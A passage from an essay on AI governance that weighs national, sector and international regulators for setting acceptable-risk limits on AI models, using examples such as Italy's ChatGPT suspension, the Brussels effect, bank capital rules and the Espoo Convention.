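Raman and colleagues cite variation in risk tolerance as a reason not to leave the decision to developers, but it is also a reason not to leave it to a single regulator. Even if American officials consulted the public well before setting a limit for an American model, people in Nigeria and Indonesia would still bear some of the risk without having had a say. The regulator would have a better claim than the company to speak for Americans, but not for people in other countries.

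Even an accurate test result may not hold in another country. Levy and Perl suggest dividing a system's permitted failure rate among conditions according to how often each occurs. The table applies this, with invented figures, to a braking system that is allowed to fail at most once in a million hours.

| Condition | Failures per million hours in that condition | Share of hours, country A | Share of hours, country B |
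|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sun glare | 5 | 5% | 20% |
| Scratched lens | 25 | 1% | 1% |
| Overall failures per million hours | | 1.0 | 1.75 |

The system barely passes in country A and fails in country B, although both countries have the same limit and the cars are identical. Language creates a similar problem for chatbots. Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a regulator that tests only in English could approve a model whose safeguards work poorly in Hausa.

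Each country can decide which models people may use within its borders. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, until the company made changes. Such limits respect differences between countries and work fairly well when a model's users are also the people it might harm, but they do not protect a country from attackers abroad. If Italy banned a model that was good at cyberattacks, a criminal elsewhere could still use it against an Italian hospital. A small country may also hesitate to ban a model because the developer could leave its market.

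Sector regulators can set limits for how a model is used in their own field. A health regulator can limit mistakes in triage, and an energy regulator can limit errors in the control room of a power grid. They know what the model replaces and who would suffer if it failed. Two hospitals in the same country could have different limits if only one had doctors to check the model's decisions. But people can misuse a model at home without a licence from any sector regulator, so these limits don't cover many of the worst risks.

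A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may apply that market's rules everywhere, because making two versions of a product would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the European Union. For AI, the effect should be strongest for rules about how a company trains a model or protects it from theft, since the same trained model usually serves many countries. It should be weaker for rules about what a chatbot may answer, because a company can filter answers differently in each country.

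This could give people in poor countries protection that their own governments could not have obtained. But it could also deny them a useful system because European officials, whom they cannot vote out, have good hospitals and reliable grids at home and see little need for it.

Governments could agree on a minimum level of safety for every frontier model and let each country demand more. Banking works roughly like this. Regulators from the major economies agree on how much capital banks should hold, and countries such as Switzerland require more from their largest banks. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds should be internationally harmonised (1.14).

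Stricter national rules are useful for harms that stay within a country, such as biased hiring software, but they cannot give a country its own level of pandemic risk. Suppose three countries would accept a yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A pandemic would reach all three, so they all face the same risk whatever their national rules. If they must agree unanimously, the most tolerant country can veto any limit stricter than 1 in 1,000, and the most cautious one then faces a hundred times the risk it would accept. If the most cautious country decides, the others may lose medicines they consider worth the risk. A majority vote would set the limit at 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the risk the most cautious country would accept and a tenth of what the most tolerant one would.

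None of these voting rules gives every country the limit it wants. The countries could make a compromise easier to accept by sharing the benefits. For instance, the tolerant country could receive cheaper medicines in return for agreeing to a stricter limit. They could also apply the shared minimum only to harms that cross borders and leave the rest to national and sector regulators, so they would have fewer differences to settle.

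Enforcement would still depend heavily on the few countries where frontier developers have their staff and computers. If those countries refused to join, the others could restrict sales but could not stop a company from training a model. As a more modest step, the developer's home country could count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home when setting its limit, and consult other countries first.

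Environmental law has a precedent for consulting people abroad about risks that could affect them. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, requires a country planning a project that could seriously harm its neighbours' environment to notify them and let their citizens comment. In 2016 the committee that oversees the treaty found that Britain had broken it by failing to notify other countries about the new reactors at Hinkley Point. Britain then invited their comments, but it did not have to stop building. A similar rule for AI would let people abroad comment on the decision but would not give them a vote.
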